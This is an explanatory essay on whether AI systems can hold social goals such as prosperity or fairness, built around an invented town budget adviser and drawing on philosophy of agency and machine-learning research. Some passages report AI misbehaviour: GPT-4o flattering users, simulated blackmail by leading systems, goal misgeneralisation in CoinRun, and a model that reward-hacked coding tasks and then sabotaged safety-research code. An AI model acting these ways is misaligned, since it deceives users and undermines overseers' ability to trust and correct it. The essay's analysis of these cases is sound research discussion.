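# Can an AI System Have Prosperity, Wellbeing, Fairness or Peace as Its Own Goal?

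## What could it mean to say that an AI system aims at prosperity or wellbeing?

People often say that artificial intelligence (AI) systems have goals. Some of these are social goals, which are defined by how people fare together, such as prosperity, wellbeing, fairness or peace. A goal attribution is a statement that a system has a goal, made to explain, predict or judge what the system does. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when such statements are true. They use words like "agent" and "goal" differently, so the same statement about a system's goals can mean several different things.

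An invented case helps separate them. A company builds a budget adviser for a small town's council, a program that reads the council's accounts and drafts a yearly budget. During development, forecasting software estimates how each draft would affect the town's total household income after five years. The engineers use that estimate as a score, and over many thousands of drafts they adjust the adviser so that its drafts score higher. Then they install it in the town hall with a standing instruction, "promote prosperity". The company, which builds and trains the system, is its developer, and the council, which puts it to use, is its deployer. A month later a councillor tells the local newspaper that the adviser aims at prosperity.

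The councillor's sentence has at least six readings, and any one of them can be true while the other five are false.

### Six readings of one sentence

The councillor may be talking about the company's mission. On that reading, the sentence is true, regardless of any facts about the program, if the people who run the company guide it toward prosperity, for instance by turning down profitable work that would make towns poorer. Suppose the same company sells a ledger checker. It is scored on arithmetic errors, its makers and buyers want it for correct totals, and correct totals don't make the town richer. The ledger checker aims at prosperity only in the sense that its company has prosperity as its mission. OpenAI makes the same distinction about itself. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but the company does not want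 its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

An assigned purpose is what a system's makers or users intend it to achieve. A council could assign the purpose of prosperity even to a pocket calculator. Suppose a developer that cares only about sales trains a program to spell correctly, and a council buys it hoping to make the town richer. The program produces neat reports that nobody can act on. It aims at prosperity only in the sense that the council uses it for that purpose. The instruction "promote prosperity" is good evidence of an assigned purpose, but it does not show how the program responds to it.

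The training objective is the score that training adjusts a system to raise. In the town's case, that score only loosely represents prosperity, because forecast household income is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Total income would also rise if three rich families moved in, even if existing residents were no better off. A system can also aim at prosperity only in the sense that its training objective does. Suppose a student with no interest in towns borrows the company's score to compare two training methods. The training fails, and the resulting program copies last year's budget whatever the circumstances. Its training objective was roughly prosperity, but nothing it does leads to prosperity.

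A pursued goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour works towards, changing means when circumstances change. We can test whether the adviser pursues prosperity by changing its circumstances. If the council forbids grants to businesses, its next drafts should turn to other means, such as cheaper workshop rents or a better bus service. If new figures show that the grants were making the town poorer, the drafts should stop recommending them. A program could pass such tests even if its developer trained it for readable prose, the council bought it to shorten documents, it never mentioned prosperity, and the council threw every draft away. That would be strange, but the program would still have prosperity as a pursued goal.

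Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals of this kind. They studied about the simplest goal available, having a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) move one step at a time to a marked square on a grid. The researchers rotated the grid, reflected it, transposed it and swapped the start with the finish. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, as one would expect if the model was aiming at the square rather than following a habit tied to one layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal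 moves went towards it. So "it aims at the square" describes this system well, but not exactly. A grid also has a best next step that software can compute, whereas a town budget does not.

The next reading is the professed value, an end that a system says it holds. This reading is true if the system produces such statements when asked. A chatbot run to tell jokes might say it values shared prosperity simply because such statements are common in the text it learned from. The verb "says" is itself a little misleading because, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, it invites readers to picture a speaker who means something. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They also discuss evidence that language models can answer from several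 incompatible moral perspectives, so the same chatbot may profess thrift instead if the question is worded differently.

Finally, prosperity may be only a side effect of what a system does. A program whose only job is to save on road repairs recommends closing a street, and trade picks up because market stalls move in. The program would have made the same recommendation even if the closure had caused trade to collapse. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, contrast a sponge larva swimming towards light with a grain of sand carried by the current. Both may follow the same path, but only the larva's movement serves to get it somewhere.

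In the town hall example, several readings may be true at once. The adviser certainly has prosperity as its assigned purpose, and its training objective is a rough proxy for prosperity. The newspaper's readers will probably take the councillor to mean that prosperity is the adviser's pursued goal, but the story so far gives very little evidence about whether it is.

### How a goal might get into a language model

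Suppose the adviser is built on a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text and usually trained further to answer and act as an assistant. A neural network is a very large calculation with adjustable numbers. In the first phase of training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of a word. Training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text. Chai and Railton stress that this procedure is generic, in that nobody programs in rules or goals. The score at this stage measures only prediction. But the text includes budgets, manifestos, economics textbooks and countless people declaring what they care about, and the network learns to continue all of it. A model can therefore produce statements that it cares about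 prosperity before anyone has tried to make it care.

A network that only continues text makes a poor adviser. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that the models get further training on text laid out as conversations, in which they play one participant, the assistant. Developers also collect ratings of the answers, from people or from other models, and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The training objective is now approval, which is again a proxy. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model had the unintended effect of making it flatter its users, to the point of validating their doubts and reinforcing negative emotions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability for AI agents, reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to the weight it had given to various reward signals,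 including user feedback.

A developer can also use written principles to train a system. *Claude’s Constitution*, an early Anthropic page on the method, describes two phases. In the first, the model learns to criticise and revise its own answers using a list of principles. The second is reinforcement learning, in which an AI system, instead of human raters, applies the principles to pick the less harmful of the possible answers. If the budget adviser's developer put prosperity on such a list, prosperity would enter the training objective, but only as a model's judgement of which answer fits the principle better.

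Training on text about good conduct can also change what a model does. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports training a model on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. The model's misconduct rate fell to zero in tests where it faced a dilemma itself and could act. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, or on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, also helped, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. So what a model professes and what it pursues can be linked, but the link is not guaranteed. OpenAI warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The budget adviser, for example, might score well because it has learned where the forecasting software is too optimistic. It would then appear to pursue prosperity only until somebody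 replaced the software.

A loop turns such a model into something that acts. The *Model Spec* describes this loop for OpenAI's systems. The model generates a message addressed to an external program, such as a search engine or a payment system. The program's response is added to the conversation, and the model runs again with the response in view, until it generates a signal that it has finished. Chai and Railton say that most modern AI agents also have components for planning and memory. An observer can learn little about whether an adviser has a pursued goal if it writes one draft a year, but can learn more if it can query tax records, write to landlords and watch the results, because it then has many chances to change its means.

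Developers disagree about which goals an AI system should have. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 has a rule headed "No other objectives", under which the assistant may pursue only the goals that its instructions entail. It must not adopt others, such as making revenue for OpenAI, preserving itself or enforcing morality. It should consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets the rules, but it should not act directly to further that aim unless explicitly instructed to. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes in an August 2026 revision, and none of them concerns this rule. A council's instruction to promote prosperity would count as an explicit instruction, so the rule would allow the adviser to pursue prosperity because the council asked, within the limits the council set.

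In the current constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), Anthropic instead hopes that Claude will care about the world and hold its values as genuinely its own, but for now asks it to prioritize not undermining human oversight. Both companies concede that their models may fall short of what the documents describe. The two documents are therefore strong evidence of what the developers want, but much weaker evidence of what the models pursue.

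### Tools, agents and moral agents

A tool serves the ends of whoever uses it and takes no steps of its own towards them. A spreadsheet is a tool. An agent selects actions in the light of a goal and adjusts them to what happens. Chai and Railton break this down into seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing the surroundings and the available options
- having goals and putting resources into them
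- attaching expected values to possible actions
- choosing between those actions
- planning ahead and keeping track of progress
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this more or less without outside control

On this scale, a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room has a modest claim to be an agent. Today's AI agents rank higher, but Chai and Railton observe that humans still set most of their end goals, so the systems are free mainly to choose sub-goals and plans. A moral agent must also be able to grasp moral reasons, act on them and bear responsibility for what it does. A fox, for example, is an agent, but we don't hold it morally responsible for killing hens.

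The line between tool and agent is blurry. OpenAI calls its assistant "fundamentally a tool" but, in the same document, allows it to book a business trip. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for systems in between, which can pursue specified goals with some independence while their objectives and limits still come from human design and use. An AI budget adviser with access to the payment system would be an example.

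Much of the disagreement over whether AI systems are agents comes from people using different standards for agency. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) denies that current systems have agency in any meaningful sense, but it requires an agent to have an intention of its own, make a conscious decision and ultimately bear responsibility, which comes close to moral agency. *How to Count AIs* holds that AI agents already "promote goals of their own". Its evidence includes, among other things, simulations in which leading systems attempted blackmail although no human had explicitly trained or asked them to. Such behaviour does not show that a system makes conscious decisions, but it is real whether or not the system does. Whether such goals belong to the system or to its makers remains in dispute.

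The philosopher Jeff Sebo has suggested distinguishing three levels of agency, which Facal (2026) summarises in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those and revise them for reasons. Sebo advises people to ask which capacities matter for the question at hand, rather than whether a machine is "really" an agent. Minimal agency seems to be enough for the councillor's sentence if it is read as a claim about a pursued goal, but blaming the adviser for a bad budget would require much more.

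None of this depends on whether the adviser has wellbeing itself. A newborn baby has wellbeing but doesn't aim at anyone's, and a program might steer a town towards better health and longer lives without anything going well or badly for the program. Freire and colleagues point out that attributing agency to a system does not automatically imply that it has experiences or welfare. Askell and Carlsmith are openly uncertain whether Claude has wellbeing, which is a serious but separate question. From here on, "wellbeing" means people's wellbeing.

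### Whether the statement is true, and whether it does harm

Suppose tests show that the adviser does pursue higher household income, by whatever means the council leaves open. The councillor's statement is then close to true, but it can still do damage if the council closes the library and tells angry residents that the adviser decided on it for the sake of prosperity. Now suppose the tests show that the adviser pursues no goal, and a clerk says the adviser "wants" the bridge repaired. The remark is literally false, but it probably hurts no one, because everybody in the office knows the clerk means that the bridge is in the latest draft.

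Whether a goal attribution is true and whether making it is harmful are therefore separate questions that need different evidence. Judging its truth requires facts about the system and an account of what it is to have a goal, while judging its harm requires facts about whom listeners trust and blame after hearing it. Freire and colleagues treat the questions separately. They first examine whether attributions of agency and understanding are warranted, then sort twenty-one concerns about treating machines as human-like into five groups. *AI Narrative Breakdown* separates the questions less clearly, arguing both that calling AI systems independent agents is a mischaracterisation and that doing so diverts attention from the organisations responsible. Both claims may be correct, but a company can deflect attention with a true description as easily as with a false one, so proof of the diversion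 would not show that the adviser has no goal.

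## If people gave a machine its purpose, can the purpose belong to the machine?

One natural reply to the councillor is that the budget adviser has no aims at all. The company built it, the council installed it, and any aims involved are theirs. This is the tool argument, and written out in full it has five lines:

1. An artefact's purpose comes from the people who make and use it.
2. An AI system is an artefact.
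3. So an AI system's purposes come from the people who make and use it.
4. A purpose that comes from someone else belongs to them, and not to the thing they gave it to.
5. So an AI system's purposes belong to its makers and users.

People usually leave the fourth line unstated because it is obvious for a hammer. The word "purpose" is also ambiguous. If it means assigned purpose, the conclusion is true by definition, so the argument is interesting only if it also covers pursued goals.

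One argument that a purpose given by people does not belong to the machine goes back to Aristotle. An oak grows and makes acorns because of what an oak is, but a bed is for sleeping only because people make and use it that way. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies this to AI systems, whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment. But Fourie adds that once people impose an end, other things become necessary for reaching it, as bricks are for a house. So even on this account, a system rewarded in training for planning far ahead may start acquiring resources when they are scarce, although no designer asked for that.

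### Popa's version

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, grants machines much more than a bed has. Popa adopts a definition of minimal agency on which an agent is distinct from its surroundings and acts in them by itself, according to some goal or norm. Some AI systems qualify. Popa's example is an app that monitors a user's mental health, learns to recognise warning signs that no programmer listed, and can set sub-goals. If a user's messages are ambiguous, the app might overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise accordingly. Popa argues that the workings of the software alone cannot explain why it errs in that direction, and that we also need to know that the designers wanted people to seek help. A human goal is therefore part of what makes the app an agent, which is what "constitutive" means in the title. On this view, the goal the app follows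 belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved the app.

Popa argues that animals differ from machines because biology gives them the goals of survival and reproduction, even if they cannot represent those goals, whereas a machine always exists because of somebody's project. Even if scientists built artificial organisms that could breed, the offspring would exist because breeding used fewer resources than making each generation from scratch. Bryson and Kime call learning systems mere tools in arguing that responsibility rests with developers. Popa does not, because a hammer's shape shows what it is for, while a learning system's inner workings are often unintelligible, so an observer needs to know the human goal to make sense of its behaviour.

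This is persuasive about malfunction. If the app marks a user as recovered too early, that is a failure only because of the designers' purpose. But explaining why a system has a goal doesn't show whose goal it is. A father's ambition may explain why his daughter practises the violin every morning, and she may still be ambitious herself. Popa holds that an agent of the more advanced kind pursues its own goals, and that setting goals and writing them into designs is specifically human. But Popa is willing to attribute the goal of survival to a bird, which did not set that goal for itself either. The relevant difference is that the app had a designer. So this version also assumes that a goal can't belong to a machine if it belongs to the machine's designer.

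### The torpedo dispute

Engineers faced the same question during the Second World War. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering says the essay they wrote with Arturo Rosenblueth grew out of that work.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. They admitted that this was vague, and tightened it with negative feedback, in which the gap between the object and its goal controls what the object does next so that the error is corrected.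 A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement is not directed to any final condition. People use guns for definite purposes, but a gun can be fired just as well without a target. They called a target-seeking torpedo, however, "intrinsically purposeful". All three objects have assigned purposes, but only the torpedo has anything like a pursued goal, and the definition does not refer to who built the object.

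They supported the comparison with a medical case. A machine that overcorrects swings more and more widely and misses its target. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, do the same when they lift a glass of water, and they spill it. If one analysis fits both the patient and the machine, it is hard to insist that only the patient's movement can have a purpose.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to almost all of this. Taylor pointed out that, on their definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. A more serious objection was that it is difficult to pick out the goal of a machine's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run leads to a hit, then an explosion, then wreckage on the seabed. We call the hit the goal, perhaps only because the navy wanted a hit.

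Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that October in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), arguing that if purpose applies to living things, it also applies to machines that show the same observable behaviour. They also criticized Taylor for not defining purpose. Taylor accepted the criticism and defined it in terms of desire and belief. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it.

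Feedback answers part of Taylor's objection. Suppose the torpedo steers by engine noise. It will turn after a noisy decoy towed across its path, and it will lose the ship if the ship cuts its engines. Such trials show that the torpedo's behaviour is organised around the noise, whatever the navy had in mind. But they would not reveal the goal of winning the war, which is the navy's alone. Feedback is also hard to apply to goals that do not exist yet. Rosenblueth and colleagues required signals from the goal at some point, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler later objected that a cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole, where there is no mouse to send any. Similarly, prosperity five years from now sends no signals today, so the budget adviser has to steer by a forecast.

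### Borrowed meaning and borrowed purpose

John Searle's work on the mind gives the tool argument a more general basis. In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something, as a belief can be about rain. A shopping list is about milk only because people use its marks to mean milk, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought about milk does not depend on anyone else's interpretation, so Searle calls its intentionality original. He thinks a computer's states have only derived intentionality, like the list. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) describes a similar view of action, that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when the machine surprises the designer.

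Daniel Dennett replied with the example of a vending machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state that amounts to "this is a quarter", and if a metal slug produces the same state, the machine has made a mistake. The machine is then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin triggers the same state, and its new owners install it to collect those coins. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but because people now use it for a different job, the state amounts to "this is a quarter-balboa", and accepting a US quarter would be a mistake.

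Searle could agree with all of that, but Dennett also claims that human minds are in the same position. Natural selection preserved our ancestors' brain states because of what those states did for survival, and on Dennett's view there is no deeper fact about what they mean. If our purposes are our own even though they came from a design process, natural selection, then a machine's purpose can't fail to be its own just because it came from a design process too.

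The best answer to Dennett is that evolution is not an agent and has no purposes of its own, whereas the council does. This difference is real, but it replaces the original objection, that the adviser's purpose came from outside, with a new one, that someone else already has that purpose. The new objection doesn't rule out the adviser having the purpose too, since two parties can have the same purpose.

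### Children, employees and sheepdogs

Ordinary cases show that a goal can come from others and still be one's own. Parents drill a girl in taking turns and sharing, and thirty years later she gives up a promotion rather than take credit for a colleague's work. Fairness is her own goal, even though her parents gave it to her. Or suppose a hospital hires two cleaners to keep infections down. One scrubs whatever the inspector will look at, while the other notices that the mops are spreading germs and replaces them. Both got the purpose from the hospital, but only the second seems to have made it their own.

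Sheepdogs are an even clearer case. Breeders who wanted wool and meat selected them over generations for gathering sheep. A sheepdog circles round when a ewe breaks away, and may try to gather ducks when there are no sheep about, but it has no interest in wool. Its goal exists because of the breeders' goal, but is different from it.

So a purpose given by someone else doesn't always belong only to the giver. A defender of the tool argument can reply that girls, cleaners and dogs have lives that go well or badly, and that budget software doesn't. That may matter, but this objection is about what the software is and no longer about where its purpose came from.

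Lynne Rudder Baker made an objection of this kind in 1981. As Berkich reconstructs it, she argued that an agent must be able to form intentions, that intending means endorsing the thought "I shall do this", and that such a thought needs a first-person perspective, which no amount of rule-governed processing could produce. Berkich replies that this standard is too demanding even for people. A caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. On Donald Davidson's account, a favourable attitude towards some result and a belief that the action will bring it about are enough, if they cause the action in the right way. Baker later allowed that a dog can reason from its own point of view about where it buried a bone without any concept of itself, and she denied that being made for a purpose gives artefacts a lesser kind of existence.

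Berkich also thinks Baker's early argument relies on too narrow a view of programming, in which every machine is like a toy car that follows the notches its owner cut into a disk. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers built maps of the terrain, compared routes and chose among them. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and admits that it still has to be shown that a computer can have beliefs and desires. The example supports Popa as much as Berkich, because people chose the destinations even though the rovers chose the routes.

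### Functions and goals

How a system acquired a goal may settle whether the goal is its own, even if the goal's source doesn't. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, distinguishes having a function from having a goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so, but a heart is not an agent. For Butlin, a system has a goal only if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to over a period of interaction with its environment.

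Butlin compares two programs. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained by supervised learning, in which feedback specifies the correct output. For each picture, it assigned probabilities to 1,000 categories, and training software then used the correct label to adjust its parameters. Its answer had no effect on which picture came next. DQN learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. Instead of the correct move, it received only the change in its score and the next screen, which depended partly on its last move. To play well, it had to learn that a move that earns no points immediately can lead to a screen where points are available.

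DQN's learning method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that climbing a ladder scores nothing but leads to a room with a treasure chest. The program estimates that opening the chest is worth 10 and climbing the ladder is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for the ladder goes up. Credit for the treasure passes back in this way to the moves that led to it, and the program comes to climb the ladder because climbing leads to the treasure.

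So AlexNet has only a function, while DQN has a goal, even though engineers chose the score. Butlin's reason is that DQN's learning process was sensitive to which outputs lead to which results. Whether a system has goals therefore depends on its history. DQN would keep its goals if engineers switched off its learning, but a program trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's every move would have none, although nobody watching the two could tell them apart. This is hard to accept for anyone who attributes goals in order to predict behaviour.

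A modern assistant is trained both to predict text and by reinforcement learning. Butlin denies that models trained only to predict text are agents, because in training their outputs do not affect their later inputs. Butlin mentions models that developers then refine by reinforcement learning, but gives no explicit verdict on them. Whether they are agents seems to depend on the details of the training. If raters score one answer and the next question has nothing to do with it, the model is much like a program learning which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin says such programs are generally not agents, because their choices do not change the situation they face next. But each word a model writes becomes part of its later input, so if each word counts as an output, even this training rewards words for what they lead to.

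The case is much clearer for a model that learns on long tasks, where it runs commands, sees what they changed and gets a score at the end. That model meets Butlin's conditions. A budget adviser built on it would probably have goals in this sense, at least to some degree, since Butlin thinks systems become agents gradually as this kind of learning explains more of what they do. But its goals would be tied to whatever the training rewarded, which in the town's case is only a proxy for prosperity.

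### A game player that ran past the coin

Even a well-chosen reward does not guarantee that a system will pursue the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program on CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, a program earned rewards for opening chests in levels where keys were scarce. In levels with plenty of keys, it collected more than it could use, much like the language model in the grid experiments that picked up a key with no door to open.

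This is goal misgeneralisation. Fourie notes that it differs from other failures to cope with new situations because the system stays competent. It is a problem for the tool argument because the engineers wanted the program to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Nobody intended it to reach the right-hand wall, so if that is a goal at all, it can't be the makers'. A defender of the argument can call this a malfunction, as Popa does with the app that misjudges a recovery, and by the makers' standard it is. But unlike a broken bed, which just collapses, this program can still jump over pits to get to the wrong place.

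CoinRun is also a difficult case for Butlin's view. Training preserved the program's habits because they led to the coin, so its history suggests that the coin is the goal, but its behaviour suggests that the goal is the wall. The coin and the wall were in the same place during training, so only a change of surroundings could separate them, as with Dennett's vending machine.

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of training levels made the error much less common. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a network that moved a mouse through a maze towards cheese. They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and by altering those parts they could partly redirect the mouse to places they chose. The network therefore contained a representation of at least some of what the mouse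 was heading for, which engineers could find and change.

Language models can also pick up goals that nobody rewarded. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model then misbehaved in ways that training had never rewarded, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The scoring was the same, so what the model learned depended on more than the score.

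### Goals that a developer hopes to pass on

The CoinRun agent's makers got a goal they hadn't intended. Anthropic hopes that Claude will hold the values in its constitution as its own. If it does, the opposite problem arises, because the model's goals will be the ones its developer wanted. Some of these goals are social, since Askell and Carlsmith include people's welfare and fair treatment among the things Claude should weigh. They answer the tool argument in the same way as the reply about the girl and her parents, by saying that everyone's character comes from somewhere. On their view, values that came from training can still be Claude's own if its actions express them coherently and it endorses them.

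Anthropic acknowledges, however, that because it trains Claude on the document, Claude's endorsement is not strong evidence that Anthropic got it right. The endorsement is also weak evidence that the goals are Claude's own, because a model that had only learned to recite the document would endorse it just as readily.

A better test would use a case where the goal conflicts with the developer's wishes. Suppose Anthropic asked the model for a town budget that quietly moved money from the poorest residents to the company's investors. A system that pursued fairness would object or look for a fairer way to balance the budget, while one whose only goal was to satisfy its developer would write what Anthropic requested. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse seriously unethical requests even when they come from Anthropic, but should not use deception or sabotage against Anthropic's efforts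 to correct it or shut it down. These limits, though set by its developer, don't stop fairness from being Claude's goal. Consistent behaviour in unfamiliar cases would be real evidence of such a goal, whereas a refusal in a case that closely resembles the training examples would show little.

The tool argument rests on the rule that a purpose from someone else can never belong to the recipient. Under that rule, the more completely Anthropic succeeded, the more certain it would be that the goals were only Anthropic's. No behaviour could count against that conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust the rule.

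### The people who wrote the training text

A language model's purposes might also come from the people whose writing it learned from. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people wrote and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because a chain of causes leads back to an author who meant him. Similarly, when the budget adviser prints "I want this town to prosper", the sentence would get its meaning from the mayors and economists who wrote such things, and any desire it expressed would be theirs.

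Language models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism can explain why these sentences have meaning. On their account, the words get their meanings from the training text, and the sentence as a whole is meaningful because the model's output depends on whether that text was intelligible, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. By contrast, a program that picks words at random might produce a sensible-looking sentence by luck, but the sentence would be meaningless.

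New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person and state true facts about them under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although no author in the training text had used it for him. So Lederman and Mahowald look for other people whose intentions could connect the name to the man:

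- The people who rated the model's answers are unlikely to be the source, because models without such ratings can probably do the task too.
- The model's creators might have built it only to measure how probable sentences are, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The person who wrote the prompt seems unnecessary, since a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- Readers are the most promising candidates, but a theory based on readers may also give meaning to a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and reliably comes before wet weather.

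If the model itself intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, the puzzle is solved. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that language models have intentions. It isn't decisive, because one can also solve the puzzle by denying that the name refers to anyone.

Their argument is about meaning, and it applies only partly to goals. The people who wrote the training text are a good explanation of the adviser's professed values, but they are much less plausible as the owners of a goal it pursues. They wanted incompatible things, and almost none of them had a view about this town's bus service. Suppose the adviser gets round the ban on business grants with a plan that nobody had proposed, then drops it when the figures turn out badly. Those writers may have supplied every idea in the plan, but they did not search for it, put it together or drop it.

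## Is a goal real if it predicts what the system does?

Suppose the councillors want to predict what the adviser will put in next year's draft. If assuming that it aims at prosperity helps them do so, that may be reason enough to call the assumption true. Daniel Dennett defended an idea of this kind for decades, and the philosopher Christian List has since applied it to companies.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

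Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three strategies that an opponent might use to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. From the physical stance, the opponent bases the prediction on the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. Tracing every current through a computer would be hopeless, so people mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the opponent assumes that every part will function as designed and works out which move the program's instructions will produce. In the same way, people can predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of.

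By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from their design. An opponent did better to work out the best move for winning, given the rules and the position, and expect the program to make it. This is the intentional stance, predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The prediction can fail because the program has a weakness or because the opponent can't find the best move. Dennett later estimated that in chess the stance usually rules out only ninety percent of the legal moves, but that still narrows thirty moves to three.

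Even a thermostat can be described from all three stances. From the physical stance, a metal strip bends as it cools. From the design stance, the heating comes on when the temperature falls below the setting. From the intentional stance, the thermostat wants the room to be at 65 degrees and believes that it is colder. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the thermostat as a borderline case because the rule and the goal are about equally simple to state. The paper contrasts it with a falling stone and with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. For AlphaGo, "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description of its main network, which would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

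In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, depending on what it senses. A physiologist would probably find nothing that all these movements share and the animal's other movements lack. They belong together because they get food. A thermostat has only one way to warm a room, so mentioning its goal adds almost nothing to the rule describing its behavior. The budget adviser may be more like the animal, because a grant, a rent cut and a new bus route have little in common on paper except their effect on the town's income.

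### Patterns and useful fictions

Readers often take Dennett to mean that goals are a useful fiction. Dennett partly encouraged this reading in the 1971 article by writing that calling something an intentional system does not imply that it really has beliefs and desires, only that people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it. The reading is still common in work on AI. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls Dennett's philosophy of mind instrumentalist. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises the intentional stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

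But Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends what he calls "mild realism", using a picture with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Dennett printed six versions with different amounts of random noise. Sending any version dot by dot takes 900 bits, one to say whether each dot is black or white. Another way to send it is to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. This message is much shorter when there is little noise, but the list grows as noise is added, until the message is no shorter than the dot-by-dot copy. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than that copy, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

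Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the way that centres of gravity are. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, as is the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock Dennett ever lost. We take only the first seriously, because it helps to represent real forces and the second doesn't. The same goes for goals. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but not whether it will work. The adviser's drafts on grants, rents and bus routes would all raise household income even if nobody in the town had noticed.

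This kind of realism is mild partly because the same behaviour can contain several patterns. Until the researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, "it is trying to reach the coin" and "it is trying to reach the wall" were equally good short descriptions of what the program did, so both patterns were real by Dennett's criterion.

### Does everything have a goal?

A common objection is that this makes it too easy to attribute goals. A utility is a number given to an outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Any behaviour maximises some utility, because we can give a 1 to whatever the system does at each moment and a 0 to everything else. A stone on a beach then maximises its utility by lying still. If having a goal just means maximising some utility, everything has a goal, and what the councillor told the newspaper was uninformative.

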